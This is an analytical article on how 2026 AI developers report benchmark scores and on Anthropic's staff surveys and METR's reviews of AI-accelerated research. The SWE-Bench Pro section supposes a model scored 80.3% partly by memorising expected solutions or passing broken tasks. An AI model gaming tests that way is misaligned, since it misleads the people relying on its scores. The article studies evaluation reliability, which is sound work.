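Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a more direct check on a 2026 model, GPT-5.4 Pro. On the main set, the model solved 52% of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the other 53. That difference has a standard error of 7.5 points, so its 95% interval runs from about −5 to +25 points. Chance could explain the difference, but the test was too small to rule out a large advantage.

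On Tier 4, an additional set of harder problems, GPT-5.4 Pro instead did better on the problems OpenAI could not access. It solved 11 of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back and 7 of the 28 to which OpenAI had access. Epoch AI also calls this difference insignificant. The difference is about 2.2 standard errors by the usual formula, which would make it significant, but that formula is unreliable for groups this small. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible ways to divide the 18 successes between the two groups, gives a 7% probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance. Neither comparison is good evidence that OpenAI's access helped GPT-5.4 Pro, and both are weak evidence about o3, an earlier model.

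By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4. Epoch AI had revised the benchmark in June, addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, so scores from before and after the revision don't come from the same test.

### A score without a budget

Chen's phrase "aggressive test-time compute settings" was the main clue in December 2024. It indicated that OpenAI had used an unusual amount of computing, but gave no amount, price or number of attempts. A reader who sees such a phrase can look for a second, lower score in the same announcement and treat it as the better forecast of the product's performance. The other clue was that nobody could use the model yet, so the released version might differ from the tested one, as later happened with Llama 4.

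Large differences of this kind still occur with released models. In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive tasks. Buntz (2026) reported in *Research & Development World* that the same model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness.

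## Launch tables for coding agents: uneven comparisons and chosen benchmarks

Differences in harness matter most when a table compares rival models. In the first days of September 2026, four developers released new models, and each reported a score on DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that carries out a software task on its own, reading files, running commands and testing its changes over many steps. Anthropic reported 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, Google 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Meta 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3 and OpenAI 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra.

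In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026), who writes a newsletter on language models, notes that the four scores don't come from one controlled experiment. Marie therefore rejects the conclusion that a reader with only these figures might draw, that Meta had the best coding model and Anthropic was far behind.

### Nine tasks between first and last

DeepSWE has 113 pass-or-fail tasks, so each is worth about 0.9 percentage points. A single run could not produce any of the four scores, so all four are probably averages of several runs. Anthropic says it averaged five trials.

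The table shows each gap divided by its standard error, first assuming the two models' results are uncorrelated across tasks, and then assuming a correlation of 0.5.

| Gap | Points | Tasks | Standard errors, unrelated | Standard errors, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 over Fable 5.1 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra over Fable 5.1 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash over Fable 5.1 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
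| Muse Spark 1.3 over Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 over GPT-6 Astra | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra over Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

None of the gaps reaches the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, but those standard errors are for single passes. If task difficulty is evenly spread, five passes per model cut them by about a third, and Fable 5.1 trails Muse Spark by about 2 standard errors even without pairing. Fable 5.1 may well have done worse on these tasks than the other three models, but the scores don't establish any order among those three.

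Datacurve, which makes the benchmark, prints margins of error on its own leaderboard. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) lists the older Claude Fable 5 at 70% ± 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 67% ± 6. The developers' launch figures have an extra decimal place but no margin of error.

### Where the comparators came from

According to Marie, Google's method notes say that results for rival models come from the rivals' publications unless otherwise stated. For DeepSWE, Google and Meta both took their competitors' scores from Datacurve's leaderboard, where every model runs in the same simple harness. Anthropic's system card says that figures for other developers' models "generally" come from those developers' published results or public leaderboards, and that Anthropic ran some tests itself.

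OpenAI gives sources for only some of its comparison scores, but matching figures elsewhere can suggest where the others came from. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, OpenAI lists 65.0%, 63.8% and 63.6% for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's system card has the same three figures, so OpenAI almost certainly copied them. If OpenAI had rerun each model five times, and the questions were evenly spread in difficulty, all three averages would match to one decimal place only about once in 2,000 tries.

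Marie found another such block on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that an agent performs by typing commands. OpenAI's row repeated Anthropic's 55.8, 42.0, 52.3 and 37.3 and added Google's 19.1 for Gemini. OpenAI seems to have changed the row soon afterwards. By 10 September it listed 44.5 for Fable 5, which matches the benchmark's public leaderboard, and 52.6 for Opus 5. It also corrected a rival's score upwards, raising Fable 5 from 87.8% to 90.2% on FrontierMath Tier 4.

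A single row of a launch table can also mix sources. In OpenAI's row for Terminal-Bench-Science, the 52.6% for Fable 5.1 matches Anthropic's average of ten trials per task. The 21.4% for Fable 5 and 30.0% for Opus 5 match the public leaderboard, which used three trials per task. Anthropic's own figures for those two models are 24.7% and 29.0%. Mixing the sources makes Fable 5.1's gain over Fable 5 look about 3 points larger, which matters little for a gain of roughly 30 points.

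Copying a competitor's score is legitimate if the developer names the source and the test conditions match. As Marie points out, it can be fairer than a rerun, because a developer may set up a competitor's model badly. OpenAI reran the Claude models on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 clinical conversations, and got 58.1% for Fable 5.1, while Anthropic had reported 62.1%. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4%, so its lead is 5.3 points with OpenAI's figure and 1.3 with Anthropic's. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 as the grader and Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8, which may explain the difference. OpenAI's rerun has the advantage of testing the models by the same stated procedure, although the grader was OpenAI's own model.

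### One model, several scores

Copied scores make comparisons uneven when the test conditions differ. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of 108 tasks that an agent performs using a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard, Opus 5 scored 75.4% in Anthropic's table. Google copied that figure, but Meta's table lists 68.3% for Opus 5 and OpenAI's lists 70.2%.

The method notes explain part of the conflict. Anthropic used the August 2026 version of the tasks and repaired some task setups and grading scripts. It reran its older models under the same conditions, so its comparison is fair, and it warned that the results aren't comparable with those from earlier versions. OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access, and took Opus 5's score from the official leaderboard, which didn't include Anthropic's repairs. Meta's lower figure might come from an earlier version of the tasks, but Marie could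 not establish the cause.

Uneven comparisons don't always favour the developer that publishes them. If Google tested Gemini on the official tasks, copying the 75.4% figure would have put its own model at a disadvantage.

The scoring rule matters even more than the version. Opus 5's 75.4% includes partial credit for unfinished tasks. If only fully completed tasks count, Anthropic's figure is 39.6%.

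The conflict is even larger on AutomationBench, which tests whole business workflows. Anthropic reports 26.9% for Opus 5 and 19.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas Meta reports 50.3% and 46.7%. Both models score about twice as high in Meta's table, so the most likely cause is a different set of tasks or a different scoring rule, rather than careless treatment of one rival. Anthropic's figures come from the benchmark's leaderboard, which uses a private set of tasks and gives no partial credit. A public set or partial credit could produce Meta's higher figures. Whatever the cause, scores from the two tables are not comparable.

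### How much the harness moves a score

An agent's harness determines which tools the model can use, which parts of its earlier work it can see, when it must stop, and whether it can try again after a crash. The table lists measured effects of such choices. Marie cites the first, and the others come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own documents.

| Test and model | What changed | Effect on the score |
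|---|---|---|
| Software tasks, GPT-4 Turbo | better agent software | up 10.7 points |
| OfficeQA Pro, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | extracted text instead of page images | 57.9% to 67.1% |
| BenchCAD, Fable 5.1 | tools for checking its drawings | 43.7% to 84.3% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol | fewer limits on the number of turns | 5.5% to 11.5% |
| Toolathlon, Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's harness instead of the public one | 76.2% to 79.9% |
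| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Opus 5 | Anthropic's setup instead of the leaderboard's | 51.8% to 52.3% |

The second row compares two versions of one model with different safeguards, so the harness may not explain the whole difference. The last row shows that the effect can be negligible. Anthropic attributes this to the latest version of Terminal-Bench, which has longer time limits and gives some tasks more memory.

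The treatment of harness crashes accounts for about 2.7 points of the 3.7-point Toolathlon difference. The public leaderboard includes 324 attempts by Opus 4.8 and counts as failures the 11 in which the harness crashed and produced nothing. Its 76.2% corresponds to 247 successes, and dividing those by the other 313 attempts gives 78.9%.

Safeguards create a similar choice because Fable 5 passes some risky questions to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8% of tasks in an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which counted Opus 4.8's answers toward Fable 5's score. Another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one with Opus 4.8's answers and one without.

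Using one harness for every model removes much of the unfairness. Willison says it is important for a fair comparison that one SWE-bench leaderboard gives every model the same system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a task), but he adds that this hides the quality of the different harnesses. That quality matters to people choosing a product, who want to know how well the model works in the software it comes with. People comparing models want everything else held equal. A launch table can be useful to either group if the developer says which comparison it made.

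### A tuned newcomer beside older scores

Marie's main complaint is that models are tested under unequal conditions. A developer may run a fresh test of its new model with the latest harness and the best settings it can find, then list the result beside older or lower-effort scores for its rivals. This biases the comparison even if every score is accurate.

One uneven comparison involves FrontierCode, a benchmark of 150 software tasks. It fails any solution that changes files outside the task's scope, even if the change is helpful. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 lost points this way and that an instruction to be brief reduced the problem, but it reported the score without that instruction. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to "avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary complexity". On one version of the test, Astra scored 64.5% and Fable 5.1 scored 63.6%.

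OpenAI disclosed the full message, which it says resembles the one in its coding product and was not optimised for the benchmark. That is a good reason to accept the score as a measure of the product. But a 0.9-point lead is no evidence that Astra is the better model when only one side had a helpful instruction.

OpenAI also notes that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". Effort controls how long a model thinks, so reporting the best of several levels is a form of best-of-k reporting. With four runs at each of five levels and evenly spread task difficulty, picking the best level would add at most about 2 points on average on DeepSWE, and Astra leads Gemini by less than that.

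Anthropic usually reports scores at maximum effort, which isn't always the level where a model does best. On FrontierCode, Fable 5.1 scored highest at medium effort, and Anthropic reported that score. If the model also peaked below maximum effort on DeepSWE, its 67.4% there understates what it could do.

Older models can lose points to limits that don't affect the new one. On OpenAI's test of recent software vulnerabilities, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, a sevenfold difference. According to a footnote to the table, a 300-turn limit lowered Sol's score, and Sol reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra's score is about 3.4 times that figure. The test also has only 20 vulnerabilities.

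### Seven tests out of 212

Each developer also decides which benchmarks to show. METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Mythos 5.1 is the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic about this and other Anthropic models, "including scores on 212 benchmarks".

Anthropic's public documents show far fewer tests. The count below treats variants, such as the three versions of SWE-bench, as separate tests. The launch table's list comes from the website claudefa.st.

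| Where the scores appear | Tests | Share of 212 |
|---|---|---|
| System card, all chapters | about 50 | 24% |
| System card, capabilities chapter | 39 | 18% |
| System card, summary table | 13 | 6% |
| Launch post, comparison table | 7 | 3% |

The ratio can't show that Anthropic hid bad results. Some of the 212 benchmarks may have scores only for older models, since METR's wording covers those too. Anthropic's capability index seems to use 46 benchmarks for Mythos 5.1 and 97 for its predecessor, Mythos 5. Others of the 212 may be near-duplicates, tests that every recent model passes, or tests too sensitive to publish. Anthropic also gave the scores to an outside evaluator, which a company trying to hide bad results would be unlikely to do. However, METR's summary doesn't list the scores, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

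The ratio does show how much room there was for selection. If a new model were exactly as good as its predecessor on 212 unrelated benchmarks, chance alone would produce about five statistically significant leads, enough to fill five rows of a seven-row table.

Comparing the tables is more informative. In Anthropic's summary table, Fable 5.1 leads all the listed comparators on eight of 13 tests. The launch table includes six of those eight and none of the other five. There is a 1.6% chance that six tests picked at random from the 13 would all be ones the model led. It also came first on the launch table's seventh test, CursorBench. Anthropic therefore probably chose the rows partly for the results, or for something closely related, such as how much room for improvement a test still had. Scores on ARC-AGI-1, one of the five tests the model didn't lead, are already close to 100%.

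DeepSWE appears in neither table. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1's score of 67.4% in the body of the system card, without the scores of any other models. OpenAI's table lists higher scores for both Fable 5 (69.9%) and Opus 5 (73.7%). Anthropic writes that the benchmark's hidden tests sometimes reject valid solutions, and that Fable 5.1 scored lower because it did some tasks more thoroughly than they required. This may be true, but a reader of the summary table would not learn that there was a low score to explain. But Anthropic also left out FrontierSWE, where Fable 5.1 came first, so unfavourable results can't be the only reason for an omission.

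Selection also can't account for the largest lead in the launch table, Fable 5.1's 23.6-point lead over Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench-Science. Even using the larger of the errors Anthropic gives, 4.5 points per model, the lead is 3.7 times the standard error of the difference. In 212 comparisons of equally good models, the chance of at least one lead that large is about 2%.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) calls the two models "the world's most advanced models for coding and knowledge work". The DeepSWE scores cast doubt on the coding claim, but an outside index that combines many software benchmarks supports it. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, an analysis for Epoch AI, reports index scores of 167 for Fable 5.1 and 164 for GPT-6 Astra.

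Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026), which uses private code from real companies, also ranks Fable 5.1 first, at 38.8%, and Astra second. This is weaker evidence than the total of 640 runs might suggest, because each of the eight systems had only 80 runs, all on the same ten tasks. The standard error is about 5 points if the 80 runs are independent, but up to 15 if success depends entirely on the task.

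OpenAI's choice of headline charts follows the same pattern as Anthropic's table. OpenAI put five tests at the top of its launch post, and Astra leads the compared models on all of them. Tests where Astra trails appear further down, including Humanity's Last Exam, where it scored 57.2% against Fable 5.1's 65.0%.

Astra's lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the five headline leads, is only 2.1 points (57.9% to Fable 5.1's 55.8%). Anthropic gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for its models on this test, which is consistent with treating all 660 or 990 attempts as separate observations. With only 66 tasks of evenly spread difficulty, the standard error when generalizing to similar tasks is nearly 4 points. Astra's lead is about half that, before including any error in its own score.

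### Tests that disappear between launches

A reader can also compare a developer's launch table with its previous one. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, three months before the September launch. CodingFleet, a website that reviews coding models, lists GPQA Diamond, FrontierCode Diamond, the Legal Agent Benchmark and Blueprint-Bench 2 among the tests from the June launch. None of these four is in the September table. Anthropic kept Humanity's Last Exam, replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1, OSWorld-Verified and GDPval-AA (a test of office work) with newer versions, and added Terminal-Bench-Science, AutomationBench and CursorBench.

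Some of these changes have obvious reasons. Fable 5 already had 94.5% on GPQA Diamond, a science test, in the June table, which left little room to improve. The removal of FrontierCode is more suspicious. In June, Fable 5 scored 29.3% on the benchmark's Diamond subset, more than twice the 13.4% of Anthropic's previous model. In September, Fable 5.1 scored slightly below Fable 5 on two other subsets, and Anthropic left the benchmark out of the launch table, though it reported and explained the decline in the system card. Anthropic also left out the Legal Agent Benchmark, even though its reported score there had risen from 13.3% to 19.1%. Changes in the grading software make that rise hard to interpret, but a fall in the score was clearly not the reason for dropping the test.

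When a test disappears from a launch table, a reader can check whether the system card still reports the score. If it does, the developer published the result but chose not to emphasise it. If the score is missing there too, the reader can look for an outside result before assuming that the developer is hiding a poor one.

### SWE-bench Verified and the case for audit trails

The most prominent benchmark to disappear was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, of which OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. OpenAI introduced it in August 2024 as a more reliable version of an older benchmark and retired it on 23 February 2026. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, summarises OpenAI's three reasons. Some tests required details missing from the task description, such as a particular function name. Others checked for behaviour that was not part of the task. The tasks had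 also been public for so long that models might have learned the solutions in training.

The retirement left a blank in other developers' tables. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) compared Anthropic's models with GPT-5.5 and listed SWE-bench Verified scores of 95.0% for Fable 5 and 95.5% for Mythos 5, but "NA" for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had announced months earlier that it no longer trusted the test, so the blank does not imply a bad score. By September, Anthropic had also dropped the benchmark from its system card.

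In July 2026, OpenAI also withdrew its recommendation of the replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. It had five engineers review each task it had flagged in the public part of that benchmark and concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The top score on the public part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

A model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score 70%, so the model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. It may have memorized the expected solutions or guessed the unstated requirements, or some tests may have been too lenient. Anthropic still listed SWE-Bench Pro in its September summary table, with 81.2% for Fable 5.1.

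Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone publishing a score would also report how people checked the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what was done to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher would report a second score for that part. OpenAI fell short of this both times it retired a benchmark, because it published its conclusions but not its verdict on each task.

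The rule would also cover developers' private benchmarks, which outsiders can't check. Ganhotra's example is "Expert-SWE (Internal)". OpenAI reported scores on it of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but gave none for rival models and didn't describe how it had vetted the tasks. OpenAI's September table includes several more internal tests. For the one on database migration, OpenAI lists scores for two Claude models as well as its own, which is an improvement, but readers still can't inspect the tasks.

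Publishing every hidden requirement could help future models pass the test without becoming better programmers. A benchmark's maker could avoid this by giving the details to an independent auditor, or by releasing them only when it retires the tasks.

An audit trail for the benchmark would also leave much of the September confusion unresolved, because sound tasks can still produce an unfair table if one model gets a better harness or a helpful prompt. Each score also needs a record of who ran the test, on which version, with which harness and effort level, and how many times. Some developers already publish parts of such a record. Google and Meta named the sources of their DeepSWE comparison scores, and Anthropic added a dated list of corrections to its June system card, including one to the effort level at which Fable 5 had done best on a business simulation.

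## Anthropic's staff surveys on automated research: sixteen answers behind a safety finding

When a model outgrows a test for dangerous abilities, its developer still has to decide whether the model is safe to release. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and settled it mainly by surveying 16 of its own staff.

Anthropic's safety policy at the time required extra safeguards once a model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Such a model might speed up AI development so much that the company could no longer assess the risks in time. Anthropic had built a set of research tasks to rule this ability out, reasoning that a model that failed them couldn't do a junior researcher's job. Opus 4.6 passed most of them. Anthropic would have considered the ability ruled out if the model had scored below 0.6 on a suite of scaled-down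 research projects, but it scored 0.6124.

Anthropic concluded that most of these tests no longer gave useful evidence, and said its finding rested "primarily on an internal survey of Anthropic staff". It reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. In its risk report of the same month, Anthropic relied on the same survey and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low.

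Anthropic called the case for this finding "more tenuous than for any previous model". Although it believed the model was below the threshold, it wrote the kind of risk assessment that its policy required for models above it.

### From five of sixteen to none

The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 had a better-than-even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its tools and surrounding software. Of the 16 respondents, 11 thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the last five. It reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic "upon reflection", and it summarized the result as 0 of 16 instead of 5 of 16.

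Anthropic had a reason to ask the five again, because several had given other answers that didn't fit, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. But it contacted only the people whose answers counted against its finding. Some of the other eleven may have misunderstood in the opposite direction, for example by imagining a harder threshold, and Anthropic doesn't report checking for this.

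Following up only with people who said yes can lower the count but never raise it. Suppose four of the 16 would say yes after careful thought, and a fifth of all participants misread the question and give the opposite answer. On average, the survey then collects 3.2 genuine yeses and 2.4 mistaken ones. Questioning everyone who said yes removes the 2.4 mistaken yeses but misses the 0.8 people who said no by mistake, so the final count is 3.2 instead of 4. Misreadings alone would not reduce four real yeses to none. People would also have to change their minds when a colleague asks about their answer.

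Anthropic disclosed the first answers and the follow-up in the system card, a page or two after the summary. When a developer reports a unanimous result, readers can check the detailed section for words like "clarified" or "upon reflection" and for the count before the clarification.

### What sixteen answers can establish

The table's calculations assume that the participants are a random sample of Anthropic's technical staff. They use the zero-failure bound for counts of zero and the Wilson interval for all other counts.

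| Way of counting | Yes answers | Share of staff who would say yes (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 5 of 16 | 14% to 56% |
| After follow-up, as published | 0 of 16 | up to 17% |
| After follow-up, leaving out one person who never answered directly | 0 of 15 | up to 18% |

Anthropic recruited a non-random sample from general research channels and maintenance roles, whereas earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users. The change was sensible because heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate, but Anthropic also conceded that people who rarely use a model can't judge it well. It doesn't say how many people it invited, so readers can't tell whether the 16 who took part differ from those who didn't.

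Even the first answers, five yeses out of 16, were some evidence for Anthropic's conclusion. The company had set no pass mark in advance, but wrote that it would expect many yeses, from most or all parts of the company, for a model that had crossed the threshold. If 60% of staff would say yes about such a model, a survey of 16 would produce five or fewer yeses only about 2% of the time. Anthropic could have published the first result as its headline figure and based its argument on that.

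All these percentages describe how staff would answer, not the chance that the model qualifies. If every participant privately put that chance at 45%, all 16 would answer "unlikely" and the result would be 0 of 16, the same as if everyone had put it at 1%. Asking 1,600 people would measure the share of yeses much more precisely but still wouldn't distinguish between estimates below one half. Colleagues who use the same model and discuss it together can also share the same mistake, which a larger survey would repeat.

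The survey's productivity figures also have a small-sample problem, because one high estimate raises the mean considerably. Participants estimated that Opus 4.6 made them between 30% and 700% more productive, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. If all 16 gave an estimate, the mean without the 700% answer would be about 115%.

### METR's review

The nonprofit METR reviewed this part of the risk report in May 2026. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations and answers to its queries. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* sorts its objections by severity and lists the small sample as a minor one.

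METR considered the answer options a more serious problem. The lowest option on the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR pointed out that this could mean any risk from 0% to 50%, and recommended either adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in a percentage. It also doubted that staff could judge the risk accurately. Its own randomised trials of how AI affects software developers had made it sceptical of people's estimates of AI's effect on their work, especially with a model they had not used for long.

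One of METR's minor objections was to the survey's wording. Anthropic had named the survey after "ASL 4", the stricter safety level at stake, and told participants at the start that it was a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR accepted that a survey may state its purpose, but thought the title and opening made answers that ruled the level out somewhat more likely. It also thought the table's label might lead people to understate what the model could do. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone in the follow-up conversations, though it had only the summaries to go by.

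Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no. One of the five people it contacted never directly answered the question about the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and wrote in the risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR called this a miscount and suggested instead that fifteen people gave a chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. If the sixteenth person had answered yes, the upper limit on the share of staff who agree would rise from 17% to about 26%.

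METR expected Anthropic to correct the summary and to add the word "modest", because the survey had asked about modest improvements to the software around the model and the risk report had omitted the word. METR therefore published two reviews, one of the report as it stood on 27 April and one that assumed both corrections, and recommended the earlier version to readers. Anthropic could have vetoed publication under the terms of the pilot, but it didn't, and it made no redactions.

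Two of METR's other criticisms concerned Anthropic's argument rather than the survey. METR said Anthropic had treated the automation of AI research as an early warning for automated research in other fields, such as biology, without giving evidence that AI research would be automated first. It also said a model could speed up AI development dramatically without completely replacing anyone, for instance by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

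METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use with no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the risk report.

Readers could find the selective follow-up and the 50% cut-off from the system card alone. The missing answer, the full wording of the options and the survey's title became known only because Anthropic showed METR the survey questions and answered its queries.

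### Eighteen answers without a follow-up

Two months after Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave the model a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on the software around it. This time Anthropic published the initial answers without following up with any respondents. It wrote, "We suspect those numbers would go down with a clarifying dialogue", as they had for the previous model.

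The suspicion may be right, but Anthropic supports it only with the earlier follow-up, in which the numbers could not have gone up. Publishing the raw count beside the opinion was still better than publishing only a corrected count, because readers can discount the opinion. METR had sent Anthropic its draft list of objections on 25 March, two weeks before the card appeared, but Anthropic doesn't connect the two.

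If the person who said "already" was not also among the four, five of 18 people (28%) leaned towards yes. For Opus 4.6, the first answers were five of 16 (31%). The share of yeses hardly changed, although Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. With samples this small, the 95% margin on the difference between the two surveys is about plus or minus 31 percentage points, so the share of staff who would say yes could have risen by 25 percentage points without the surveys showing it.

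Anthropic gave the survey less weight this time, calling the results "consistent with" Mythos Preview not being a replacement. Its main reason for the finding was that, in daily use, the model did not seem close to replacing research staff, particularly senior ones. The officer responsible for the safety policy based that judgement on talking to employees and watching them work. Anthropic conceded that this basis was hard to show to outsiders, and instead printed examples of the model's failures, including the 160 reruns in search of a lucky timing.

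### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By then Anthropic had changed the threshold. Under its revised policy, the threshold is met if AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the speed part of the version in force since July is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but had no part in METR's work on Anthropic's pace.

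Anthropic addressed this threshold in its August 2026 risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its products, and that AI made its research significantly faster. The public wording was that research was not yet faster "by a factor of 2". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz welcomed how much had been disclosed, presuming that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

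METR also read a private version of the report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), that version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the same document that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

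The public statement accurately described that estimate, since a factor of 1.97 is below 2. But no measurement of this kind is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's later estimate has a 95% interval 1.3 wide, more than 40 times the difference between the two numbers. Reporting only which side of the threshold the estimate fell on hid how close it was.

Anthropic has a better defence, which is that the word "because" limited its public statement to the speed-up that AI caused, and some of the acceleration had other causes. If research were moving at twice the old pace and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, as METR later guessed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times, and the statement would be true. However, the policy's test is easier to meet. As Cotra describes it, overall progress has to double, and AI only has to be a plausible cause.

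Anthropic also published a lower bound that autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's findings, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. "At least 1.5" and "not yet 2" are both true of 1.97, but most readers who saw only one of these phrases would imagine a lower number. When a developer states only which side of a threshold an estimate falls on, it is useful to ask how far the estimate is from that threshold.

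METR responded to the August report on 5 November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### METR's own estimate

On the same day, METR published its own measurement of Anthropic's pace. METR staff had worked on it at the company from August to October, with effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, including scores for unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

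The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic adapted from one by Epoch AI. It combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR calculated that this number rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the alternatives METR tried.

| Calculation | Pace relative to the earlier period |
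|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range over other reasonable ways to do the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

Three of these figures, 1.1, 1.4 and 2.9, fall outside the 95% interval. According to Brinsa, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The low and high results come from changing an assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The interval therefore understates METR's uncertainty. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 reflects it better, and readers can use that range to check for cherry-picking. METR's 1.9 lies near the middle, so METR didn't choose the most dramatic version.

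Adding or removing a few models also changes the result. Mowshowitz reports that the ratio was about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card, and that adding the newer internal models raised it to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a one-time jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fits the points quite well.

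The ratio depends just as much on its denominator, the earlier rate. METR warned that Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later pace look faster. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist builds on this to offer another explanation for the speedup. In 2024, OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Nobody credited AI coding agents for that speedup, because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's pace of improvement doubled only in late 2025, so the company may have gained from the same kind of training a year later.

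METR's view differs from nostalgebraist's for the most recent period. METR agreed that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and it confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. But it guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic removed the reasons for that guess, among other things, from the published text, so readers can't weigh them against nostalgebraist's.

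Staff opinion also counted in this assessment, though far less than in February. In informal emoji polls on the office messaging system, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The polls also measured individual speed, which can rise more than overall progress because researchers who write code faster may still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of overall progress might require researchers to work about ten times as fast. She finds the match with the polls striking, but her estimate is very uncertain, and a poll this informal could have come out near 12 for many reasons.

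### Evidence that only METR saw

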